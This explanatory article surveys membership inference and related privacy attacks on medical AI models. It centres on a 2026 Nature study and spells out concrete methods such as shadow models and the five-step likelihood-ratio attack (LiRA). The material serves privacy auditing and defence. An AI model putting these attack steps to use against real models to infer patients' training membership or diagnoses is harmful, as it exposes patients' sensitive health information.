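# Extracting patient information from diagnostic medical AI: the 2026 patient-level privacy study

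## What a diagnostic model can reveal about the patients it learned from

A diagnostic model is an AI system that takes a patient's data, such as an X-ray or a blood test, and gives a probability for each diagnosis it covers. Developers train these models on real patients' records, and someone with access to a finished model may be able to learn something about those patients. *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) showed that for some patients an attacker can tell almost without error whether their data was used in training, even when the same attack does little better than guessing over all patients together. Earlier work had mostly measured the average risk, and common medical models had looked safe by that measure. The paper was published in *Nature* in June 2026 by a team at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Imperial College London and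 the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam.

### From patient records to probabilities

Diagnostic models are trained on labelled records, each pairing a patient's data with one or more diagnoses. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG*, a public collection of chest X-rays, holds 377,110 images with labels derived from 227,827 radiology reports. For *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, a cardiologist or the recording device produced a report on each tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the compilers converted the reports into standard codes.

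The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its probabilities move towards the labels. The loss measures how far the probabilities still are from the labels. For a single yes-or-no label, the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If an X-ray is labelled "pneumonia", a model that gives pneumonia a probability of 0.30 has a loss of 1.20, one that gives 0.80 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives 0.97 has a loss of 0.03. Most chest X-ray models cover many findings at once. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used 14 labels in one public dataset and 15 in another, and averaged the loss over labels and records.

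Training reduces the model's loss on the training records, and predictions for new patients improve only to the extent that those patients resemble the old ones. The finished model therefore tends to return probabilities slightly closer to the correct label for records in its training data than for comparable records outside it. Researchers call the model more "confident" on the training records, meaning only that its probabilities are nearer to 0 or 1. The difference is often modest. According to *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, attacks that use it against standard classifiers of everyday photographs correctly tell whether a photograph was in the training data 60 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

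Much of the difference comes from overfitting. A model overfits when it performs much better on its training data than on new data from the same population, because it has fitted the quirks of individual records along with the general pattern. Hospitals have reason to avoid such models even apart from privacy, because they do worse on new patients. But a model that generalises well on average can still leak. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) doubt that these attacks matter much in practice, but accept that some records remain vulnerable in models that do not overfit. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites a proof by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy.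 The intuition is that if a dataset holds only one patient with a rare presentation, fitting that patient closely may be the only way to get the next such patient right.

### Four kinds of leakage

The headline of TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) could describe at least four kinds of attack, which differ a good deal in what the attacker starts with and what they gain.

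In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attack gives a yes or no answer, with some degree of certainty, and adds nothing to the record. Ntumba explains in Imperial College London's account of the study that "attack" here means a test of the model, not hacking.

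In the basic test, the attacker submits the record and checks the probability the model returns. A high probability proves little by itself, since some X-rays are easy to classify, so the attacker needs to know what a model trained without that record would return. To estimate this, the attacker trains one or more reference models on similar data. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle describes the comparison as a statistical test between the target model's output and that of his own model. If the target returns 0.97 for pneumonia and reference models trained without the record return about 0.80, the difference suggests that the record was in the target's training data. The likelihood-ratio attack makes this comparison precise by using reference models trained both with and without the record.

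In TUM's statement, Georg Kaissis, one of the study's two senior authors, lists three requirements: access to the target model, for example through a hospital network; the record in question, perhaps from an earlier data theft; and the computing equipment to run models on the same type of data.

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the model to infer a missing one, such as an HIV diagnosis. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), using a model that continues a patient's history from the medical codes already entered. They removed every code directly related to the sensitive condition before prompting the model. Demographic details alone revealed very little. When given the first 50 codes of a record, the model predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients,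 about 72% of whom had one.

It is hard to say how much of that is leakage. One of the team's prompts included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and predicting HIV from such a result is medically reasonable. Another prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet 31% of the model's continuations mentioned alcohol abuse, which looks more like a trace of somebody's record. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) reports the same difficulty with census data and the records of Texas patients. Several published attacks did no better than filling in the missing value from general statistics, and some did worse than always guessing the most common value.

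Reconstruction means recovering an image or record that the attacker never had. NIST distinguishes it from model inversion, which produces something typical of a class, such as a generic pneumonia X-ray, rather than any one patient's scan. The clearest medical evidence of copying comes from image generators. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators on MRI, CT and X-ray images, then used each one to produce as many synthetic images as its training set contained. On average, the output included close copies of about 37% of the training images.

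Finally, a language model can repeat text from its training data. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes from small family practices that still identified the patients. They then gave it a patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the clinic's location, all of which an appointment reminder might contain. The model reproduced passages from its training notes in 95.9% of its outputs, though 36% of the matching text was template wording such as "negative for chest pain". When given facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, it reproduced almost nothing.

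The 2026 *Nature* study concerns membership inference only. Its targets were diagnostic models, which return probabilities rather than scans or notes, and Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same uneven pattern of risk holds for other attacks. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) therefore goes too far in stating that a patient's medical data can be determined from these attacks. Getting from membership to medical data takes a further step. An attacker can repeat the membership test on the same record with a different guess for a missing value each time, such as "cancer" or "AIDS" for the diagnosis, as Domingo-Ferrer describes in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025). If everyone in the training data had the same disease, the attacker can infer the diagnosis from membership without guessing.

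### Why removing names is not enough

Before hospitals share records for research, they usually de-identify them by removing names and other identifying details. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* is de-identified to the "Safe Harbor" standard of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. *PTB-XL* replaces names with codes and dates of birth with ages. The aim is to prevent re-identification, which means linking an anonymous record back to a person. Names and passport numbers allow this directly. Quasi-identifiers, such as age, gender and postcode, can allow it in combination, because the same combination may appear next to a name in a public list like an electoral roll.

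In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker starts with a record, such as an X-ray, and already knows whose it is. The attack works if the model responds even slightly differently to that X-ray than it would have if the X-ray had not been in its training data. Removing the patient's name from the file doesn't prevent this, because the X-ray itself is unchanged. De-identification helps more against a language model that repeats notes from its training data, since the prompts that worked for Ronaghi and colleagues relied on the patient's name and date of birth.

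### When membership is itself sensitive

An attacker who already has someone's blood test may still learn more about that person from a diagnostic model. The researchers give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A routine blood test does not by itself reveal that a person has cancer. But such a model learns from people who received immunotherapy for cancer, so evidence that a particular blood test was in its training data is evidence that the person has or had the disease. This is true even if the data has no column for cancer, because only cancer patients were included.

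Reynolds describes two models of this kind in *Can AI Help Predict Which Cancer Patients Should Be Treated with Immunotherapy?*, written for the US National Cancer Institute. SCORPIO's developers built it from the records of about 2,000 patients at one New York cancer centre, all of whom had received immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of immunotherapy drug. Standard blood measurements, age, sex and body mass index were among the most useful inputs. Anyone can use LORIS, an earlier model, on the institute's website. It fits the researchers' example less well because its inputs include the type of cancer and the number of mutations in the tumour, so an attacker who held a complete LORIS record would already know the diagnosis.

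LORIS is nonetheless vulnerable to a related attack. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026), Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues queried the model through its public web page, estimated its parameters from the answers and correctly identified the group of 964 patients it was trained on from a set of published patient groups. They acknowledge that identifying a whole group is easier than identifying one person.

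If a model was trained on a broad population, both sick and well, membership in its training data may reveal little more than that a person once had an X-ray. In Ntumba's account, Ben Glocker of Imperial, a co-author of the study, contrasts such models with those built from patients who share one disease or one hospital, for which membership is more sensitive. Under a general test from Jebreel and colleagues, an attack threatens privacy only if it substantially changes what the attacker already believed. An attack on the immunotherapy model could raise the attacker's estimate that a person has had cancer from the ordinary odds to near certainty, provided that the membership test is reliable.

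Knolle illustrates the harm with a hypothetical case in which an insurer obtains such a result, perhaps through a data broker, and charges a recovered patient a higher premium without ever saying why.

### How to score an attack

A membership inference attack gives each record a score, and a higher score means the record is more likely to be a member. The attacker declares a record a member if its score is above a cut-off. The invented example below has ten patients, five of them members, and shows two possible cut-offs.

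| Patient | In the training data? | Attack score | Flagged at 0.90? | Flagged at 0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | 0.71 | No | Yes |
| D | No | 0.66 | No | Yes |
| E | No | 0.62 | No | Yes |
| F | Yes | 0.58 | No | Yes |
| G | Yes | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| H | No | 0.49 | No | No |
| I | Yes | 0.40 | No | No |
| J | No | 0.33 | No | No |

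The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags. At a cut-off of 0.50, the attacker flags four of the five members and three of the five non-members, so the rates are 80% and 60%. At 0.90, the attacker flags only patient A, so the true-positive rate falls to 20% and the false-positive rate to zero.

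Attack AUC, short for "area under the curve", does away with the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 25 pairs of a member and a non-member. Patient A outscores all five non-members, C outscores four, F and G two each, and I one. That makes 14 pairs out of 25, or an AUC of 0.56. (Medical papers use the same statistic to grade how well a model separates the sick from the healthy, and the two uses are easy to confuse.)

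False positives matter more than they appear to in the small table, because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose a model's training data cover 1,000 of a region's 100,000 residents. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag 990 people. Even if it also caught every member, about half of the people it flagged would be non-members. For this reason, researchers now often report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as one in a thousand. At that rate, Askari and Golnari caught 0.5% of members with an attack on one of their chest X-ray models, where the AUC was 0.568, and 12.4% on another, where it was 0.907.

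The attack in the table has an AUC of only 0.56, and it is weak for most of the ten patients. Patient A is the exception, though a single high score could be luck. To check, an auditor trains many models, half with A's record and half without, and calculates an AUC for A alone. This is the chance that A's record scores higher on a model trained on it than on one that was not.

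## 2008 to 2022: from group averages to a test for each record

The idea of testing whether a particular person's data is in a pooled dataset came from genetics. Computer scientists first applied it to trained AI models years later, in 2016, and for several years they mostly judged an attack by its average success over many records. A paper posted in December 2021 and published in 2022 explained that this was a mistake, because an attack that does well on average can fail to identify anyone confidently, and one with a low average can still identify a few people almost perfectly.

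### One person's DNA in a pool

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of positions where DNA commonly varies. Many such studies published only how common each variant was in the group as a whole, partly to mask the individuals in it. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that it was possible to find one person in figures like these, which geneticists and forensic scientists had assumed nobody could do.

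Their test needs the person's DNA profile, the variant frequencies in the pool, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. Everyone carries two copies of each position, so the frequency of a variant within one person is 0, 0.5 or 1. At each position, the test compares two distances:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the person's frequency, Pop is the frequency in the reference population and M is the frequency in the pool. D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population.

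Suppose the variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the reference population, and the person has it on both copies. If this person is one of 100 in a pool, the expected frequency in the pool rises from 0.500 to 0.505, and D is 0.500 − 0.495 = 0.005. This is too small to detect at a single position, because chance differences in who the other 99 people are shift the frequency by several times as much. But those differences raise D at some positions and lower it at others, whereas the person's own DNA tends to raise it. Homer and colleagues averaged D over all the positions and divided by the standard error, which made even a tiny shift detectable if it was consistent.

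The team tried this on real mixtures of DNA from people whose profiles were already in HapMap, a public catalogue of human variation. One pool contained equal amounts of DNA from each of 41 people, and another from each of 47. The team made others by diluting these with DNA from 184 more people, until each original contributor supplied well under 1% of the total. In every pool of more than 40 people, the test identified every contributor, with no false positives. It did less well on mixtures of two people, where it also flagged the contributors' close relatives. In simulations, 25,000 positions were enough to detect someone who had supplied less than 1% of the DNA, and the genotyping chips of the time covered about 500,000.

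The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker must already have a detailed DNA profile of the target and find a reference population of matching ancestry. Later attacks on AI models have the same structure but use reference models instead of a reference population.

### Shadow models and hospital stays

A trained model outputs predictions rather than frequencies. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether an attacker could use predictions alone to tell if a record was in the training data. Their attacker can submit records and read the resulting probabilities, like any customer of an online prediction service. Some of their experiments targeted models built by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and the team did not know what type of model it was attacking.

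The attacker cannot see which records trained the target, and so has no examples of how it responds to members. Shokri and colleagues addressed this by training "shadow models", their name for reference models, on data resembling the target's. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, submits those records along with an equal number it was not trained on, and labels the outputs "in" and "out". The attacker then trains another classifier to tell the two sets of outputs apart and applies it to the target's output for the record in question. The team trained a separate classifier for each category the target could predict, because outputs look different for different categories.

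Their medical test used hospital-stay records for 2006 to 2009 that the state of Texas had released. Each of the 67,330 records had 6,170 yes-or-no features, covering details such as diagnoses, causes of injury and age. The target model had to predict which of 100 common procedures was the patient's main one. Google's service trained it on 10,000 randomly chosen records, and the attackers trained ten shadow models.

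Half of the records in the test were members, so an attacker who guessed at random would be correct for about half of the records flagged. The attack was correct for 66% of the records it flagged overall, for more than 70% in half of the procedures, and for more than 85% in over 20 of the 100 procedures. These 2016 results already suggested that the risk was uneven, although each procedure's figure is still an average over everyone who had it.

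A neural network that the team itself trained on the Texas data leaked more. The attack caught 95% of its members, and 77% of the records it flagged were members. But half of the records tested were members, so the attack must also have flagged about 28% of non-members. At the same rates, if only one record in 100 had been a member, about 97% of its flags would have been wrong.

The attack's success depended heavily on how many types the target model sorted people into. On a dataset of shoppers, it did no better than chance with two types (50.5% of flagged records were members), but with 100 types, 93.5% of flagged records were members. With two types, the probabilities add up to 1, so the attacker has only one number to work with. Overfitting also mattered, but it did not fully explain the leakage. One of the Amazon models overfitted more than the Google model trained on the same shopping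 records, but leaked less.

The shadow-model attack no longer requires much skill. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave AI agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for four security tests, including a membership attack with four shadow models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 wrote the code and completed the whole audit correctly in all 18 of their runs.

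### What overfitting does and does not explain

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, worked out how overfitting helps an attacker. They measured an attack by its "membership advantage", which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for a perfect attacker.

An attacker can submit a record and declare it a member if the model labels it correctly. The attack's true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on its training data, and its false-positive rate is the model's accuracy on new data. Its advantage is the first rate minus the second. Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss with a maximum of B, in which a simple attack's advantage equals the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, all divided by B.

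The Google model of Texas hospital stays classified 67% of its training records correctly, and 52% of new ones. Anyone could therefore have attacked it without training shadow models, by flagging every record it classified correctly as a member of the training set. This attack would have had an advantage of 15 percentage points. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, about 56% of the flagged records would have been members, compared with 66% for Shokri and colleagues' attack, which used ten shadow models.

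A slightly better attack takes one query and compares the loss on the record with the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, 69% of the records this attack flagged were members, compared with 72 to 74% for the shadow-model attack. On the related CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the figures were 87% and more than 99%, respectively.

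The theorem gives the success of one simple attack. Other attacks may do better, so a small gap between training and test performance does not make a model safe. Eniolade, for example, reads too much into the theorem by citing it as evidence that this gap bounds the membership advantage.

Yeom and colleagues also proved this, using a malicious training procedure. For each training record, the procedure uses a secret key to generate a strange-looking query and a coded answer, then trains the model to return that answer. The model predicts almost as well as a normally trained one on ordinary data, but someone with the key can check almost without error whether a given record was in the training data. The procedure requires a dishonest developer, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary hospital model leaks.

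### An attack that was right 60% of the time

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, examined how such attacks reach their average success rate. They trained a model on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, using standard methods to limit overfitting, and it classified 92% of new images correctly. They then attacked it using only the loss, labelling the images with the lowest loss as members of the training set. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time.

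That result is less worrying than it sounds, because the attacker could not be sure that any image had been used in training, only that certain images had not. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently called members, 48% were, no better than a coin toss. The attack called the 1% with the highest loss non-members, and was right every time.

The images with the lowest loss are mostly easy ones that the model would get right even without training on them, while a difficult image may have a much higher loss and still be in the training set. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that early attacks applied one cut-off to all records, and that setting a separate cut-off for each record greatly improves the attack.

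Carlini and colleagues also compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker, because it reliably exposes one user in a thousand.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues proposed running a separate statistical test for each record. The test compares two hypotheses, that the record was in the training data and that it was not, to determine which better explains the target model's output for that record. The full attack, called LiRA, has five steps.

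1. Draw many random training sets from data similar to the target's. Put the record in half of them, leave it out of the other half, and train a reference model on each.
2. Submit the record to every reference model and note *p*, the probability each one gives to the correct label. Convert it to a score, φ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
3. Fit a normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in. Fit another to the scores from models trained without it, with mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out.
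4. Submit the record to the target model and compute its score in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that score by the height of the "out" curve. If this likelihood ratio is above a chosen cut-off, declare the record a member.

Step 2 converts the probabilities because they bunch up near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits them badly. On the new scale, 0.50 becomes 0, 0.73 becomes about 1 and 0.98 becomes about 4, and the scores follow a normal curve fairly closely. Assuming a normal curve also means the attacker only has to estimate two means and two standard deviations, and a few dozen models are enough for that.

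The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, provides the theoretical basis for using a ratio. It shows that, at any given false-positive rate, no other test on the same evidence identifies more members than a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. This holds only if the attacker knows both distributions exactly. LiRA estimates them, and it uses only the target model's score on one record, so a stronger attack remains possible.

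In an invented example, Patient R has an unusual X-ray, and Patient T has one that resembles hundreds of others. All the standard deviations are 1.

| | Patient R | Patient T |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of models trained with the X-ray | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mean score of models trained without it | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Likelihood ratio if the target returns 0.97 | 19 | 1.15 |
| AUC for this record | 0.98 | 0.53 |

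Suppose the target model returns a probability of 0.97 for the correct label for both patients, a score of 3.48. For Patient R, this score is 0.52 from the mean of one curve and 2.48 from the mean of the other, and the output is about 19 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data than if it was not. For Patient T, the output is only 1.15 times as likely. An attacker who looked only at the probability would treat the two patients identically.

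Even a ratio of 19 does not prove that Patient R was a member. It would raise an attacker's initial estimate of 1% to about 16%, and an initial estimate of 50% to about 95%.

### From one attack to one patient's risk

The likelihood ratio describes the result of one attack on one target model. An auditor can measure a patient's overall exposure by calculating the AUC for that patient's record from the same two curves.

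If both sets of scores follow normal curves, the difference between a score from a model trained with the record and a score from one trained without it also follows a normal curve, with mean μ_in − μ_out and variance σ_in² + σ_out². The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For Patient R, the fraction is 3/√2, or 2.12, and the AUC is 0.98. For Patient T, it is 0.1/√2, or 0.07, and the AUC is 0.53.

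Askari and Golnari give the formula in this form for their chest X-ray audit, following the 2026 *Nature* study, which also used 200 models. They checked it against AUCs computed directly from the scores, and the values matched.

Even with an AUC as high as 0.98, the attack detects Patient R's X-ray in only about 46% of the models trained on it if the attacker sets the patient's cut-off to allow false alarms in one in a thousand models trained without it. Detecting nearly all of them at that false-alarm rate would require the two means to be about six standard deviations apart instead of three.

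Estimates for individual records are also noisy because each is based on a limited number of models. Askari and Golnari measured this noise by assigning membership at random, so there was no leakage to detect. The top 1% of patients still scored about 0.61 or higher, partly because each patient's score was the highest among all of their images. In an audit of that size, Patient T's 0.53 would be indistinguishable from no leakage.

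### A safe-looking average

Suppose a model has 10,000 patients in its audit. For 100 of them the AUC is 0.98, and for the other 9,900 it is exactly 0.50. The mean is

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.505

An auditor who saw only the mean AUC of 0.505 would conclude that the attack was barely better than guessing. The mean would be the same if every patient had an AUC of 0.505, and in that case no patient would be at much risk.

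Most published studies report a slightly different average, a single AUC over all patients' pooled records. In this example, the likelihood-ratio attack would have a pooled AUC of about 0.51, which looks just as safe.

The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate shows a problem that is not visible in the AUC. For the 9,900 unaffected patients, the likelihood ratio is always 1, since their scores follow the same distribution with or without the record. An attacker who flags only ratios above 1 would catch about 0.93% of members and wrongly flag about 0.07% of non-members, making members some 14 times as likely to be flagged. Identifying the affected patients still requires an AUC for each record.

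Real chest X-ray models show a milder version of the same pattern. One of the models Askari and Golnari audited had a pooled AUC of 0.618, but 1.1% of patients had an AUC of 0.9 or higher.

### What the new attack found

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA and the earlier attacks on the same models, using 256 reference models. The table gives the share of correct answers in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, and the share of members correctly identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

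| Attack | CIFAR-10: correct overall | CIFAR-10: members caught | CIFAR-100: correct overall | CIFAR-100: members caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA was only a small improvement by the usual average, but it could confidently identify far more members than earlier attacks. Much of that gain came from comparing each record with its own reference scores, an idea that Sablayrolles and colleagues had published in 2019. On CIFAR-10, this alone raised the share of members identified from zero to 1.7%. Rescaling the probabilities and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%, and also submitting mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

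The full version of LiRA takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train new models for each new target record. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested a lighter version that uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker can prepare in advance. It measures how unusual the target's score would be if the record were not a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

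The attack also worked equally well when the reference models and the target had no training images in common. Using the wrong model design reduced its success only slightly. In one case, the share of members identified fell from 5% to 4%. But success dropped when the attacker's images came from a different source than the target's. For a hospital model, this would mean the attacker's X-rays came from other scanners or another population.

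The experiments also showed that overfitting only partly explains leakage. More overfitted models were generally more vulnerable, but among some models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, the share of training records the attack identified differed a hundredfold. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones of the same design, and more accurate models leaked more than less accurate ones. If this carried over to medicine, hospitals could not rely on choosing the model that performs best on new patients to limit leakage.

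In 2022, it was not obvious that LiRA would carry over to medical data. The main experiments used everyday photographs and text from Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues put the Texas hospital data in an appendix because they considered it too simple to teach general lessons. Researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false-positive rates for someone who can see only a model's outputs, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026).

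Carlini and colleagues also found that records were easier to detect when they were less like the rest of the training data, a result relevant to which patients are at risk. They added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how far apart the "in" and "out" scores were for each image. The distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for images of the same kinds of object from another collection, and largest for images that the team had deliberately mislabelled.

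### Why accurate models memorise rare cases

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model often has to memorize such oddities to be as accurate as possible.

He starts from the premise that a category usually contains many distinct subgroups. Pneumonia, for instance, looks different in a young adult, a patient with one lung and a patient with an unusual infection. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a dataset of *n* records, many subgroups will therefore appear exactly once.

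A record that is the only one of its kind may come from a subgroup that makes up roughly one in *n* patients, or from one that is far rarer. In the first case, more such patients will probably turn up, and a model that has learned this record's label will do better on them. In the second, learning the label is useless. The training procedure cannot distinguish the two cases from a single record. Since a long tail contains many subgroups of the first kind, the most accurate policy is to learn every such label, including the useless ones. The same reasoning covers some labelling errors, because if a mislabelled X-ray is the only one of its kind, nothing else in the data reveals the mistake.

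Feldman turned this into a theorem. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off records the model fails to fit)

where τ₁ is the expected true frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. He gives an example with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 records, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are then one of a kind. A model that doesn't fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than necessary, when the best possible error rate is about 15%.

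The theorem assumes that a model cannot infer a subgroup's label from the other subgroups. This is plausible for a truly unusual X-ray, but less so for one that differs from common cases only in degree. How much a diagnostic model needs to memorise therefore depends on how distinct its rare cases are.

Feldman also defines memorisation as the chance that a model gets a record's label right after training on all the records, minus the chance that it gets the label right after training on all the others. If the chances are 95% and 25%, the memorisation is 0.70. The simplest attack that Yeom and colleagues considered treats a correct answer as a sign of membership, and its membership advantage for a single record equals that record's memorisation. A memorised label therefore always gives an attacker some information about whether the record was in the training data.

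Feldman notes that, under this definition, the average memorisation over all records equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The gap therefore doesn't show how memorisation is distributed among records. A gap of 5 percentage points could mean that every record has a memorisation of 0.05, or that 5% of records have a memorisation of 1 and the rest have none.

A patient can be exposed without counting as memorised in this sense. Models trained without Patient R's X-ray gave it a mean score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 84% of them would predict the right diagnosis. Training on the X-ray raises this to nearly 100%, so the memorisation is only 0.16. The AUC is still 0.98, because an attacker can see the probabilities change even when the predicted diagnosis stays the same. Feldman's argument therefore explains why some leakage is hard to avoid, but it doesn't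 account for all of it.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a random 70% of the training images for each model. For each image, they then compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equal number of random images. If the memorised images had been only noise, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

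They also looked for the effect the theory predicts, in which one memorised image helps the model with one similar image later. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or about 3% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image made a significant difference, and in most pairs the resemblance was obvious. Memorisation played a much smaller role in a collection of handwritten digits, where the images vary little.

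Later work has mostly supported the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites confirmation from language tasks but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

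If Feldman is right, any method that limits memorisation, such as differential privacy, reduces accuracy. The loss is greatest for subgroups with few records, whose members a model is also most likely to memorise.

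## 2024 to mid-2026: what tests of other medical models found

Researchers have also tested medical AI systems that read doctors' notes, continue patients' histories, generate scans or estimate whether a cancer drug will work. The results range from barely better than guessing to near certainty. Much of the variation comes from how the tests were designed. Some teams attacked released models, while others trained their own models to attack. The attacker's starting knowledge also varied, from a patient's age to the complete record.

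### De-identified and rewritten notes

In *De-identification is not enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether de-identification protects clinical notes from membership inference. They trained a classifier on 8,066 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. For each summary, the classifier produced a probability for each of the 50 most common diagnosis and procedure codes. A second model used those probabilities to predict whether the summary had been in the training data.

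The attack had an AUC of 0.79, and its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 47 percentage points. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it would be right about 74% of the time. This was a worst-case audit of a model built for the test. The team trained the attacking model on some of the actual members and non-members of the classifier's training set, then tried it on the rest. An outsider wouldn't have those membership labels and would need to build a reference model first, so would probably do worse.

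The team also trained the classifier on half as many notes and cut each one from 4,000 to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words). This lowered the attack's AUC to 0.74 but also made the classifier less accurate. Sarkar and colleagues treat this as the usual trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The lower AUC is still odd, because a model trained on fewer records normally overfits more and so leaks more.

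They then replaced the real notes with synthetic ones. Software extracted up to 1,000 key phrases from each real note, and GPT-3.5 wrote a new description of the patient that contained those phrases in the same order. The team trained the classifier on these descriptions and attacked it using the original notes. The attack's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with 0.75 when the classifier was trained on the real notes. The rewriting therefore protected patients very little, which is unsurprising because each synthetic note still described one real person. The result is weaker evidence about synthetic records that a model generates from scratch.

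### Telling memorisation from prediction

A model that continues patients' histories may predict a diagnosis correctly without having memorised anyone's record. Tonekaboni and colleagues tried to distinguish memorisation from ordinary prediction in EHRMamba2, the publicly available model they tested. Its training data came from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same hospital collection, so the team could check its output against the real records. They had it generate the next 100 codes for 3,000 patients in the training data. The more of a patient's record they supplied, the closer the output came to the real continuation. But the closest matches were mostly routine laboratory tests with normal results, which are easy to guess without having seen the record.

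The tests for sensitive diagnoses, a form of attribute inference, were more worrying. The team flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the sampled continuations. When they prompted the model with the first 50 codes of a record, this method flagged 162 patients for substance abuse and was right for 58%, although only about 7% of all patients had such a diagnosis. For infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, it flagged 23 patients and was right for 41%. It also missed most cases, finding only 11% of patients with mental health conditions, the category where it did best.

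To test whether the model had memorised these patients, the team changed the age in the prompt and nothing else. A diagnosis that appeared only at the patient's exact age would suggest memorisation. In two cases they describe, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made much the same prediction for people of similar ages, and the team concluded that it was relying on general patterns. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the other codes in the prompt still came from the real patient and could be enough to trigger a memorised association at any age.

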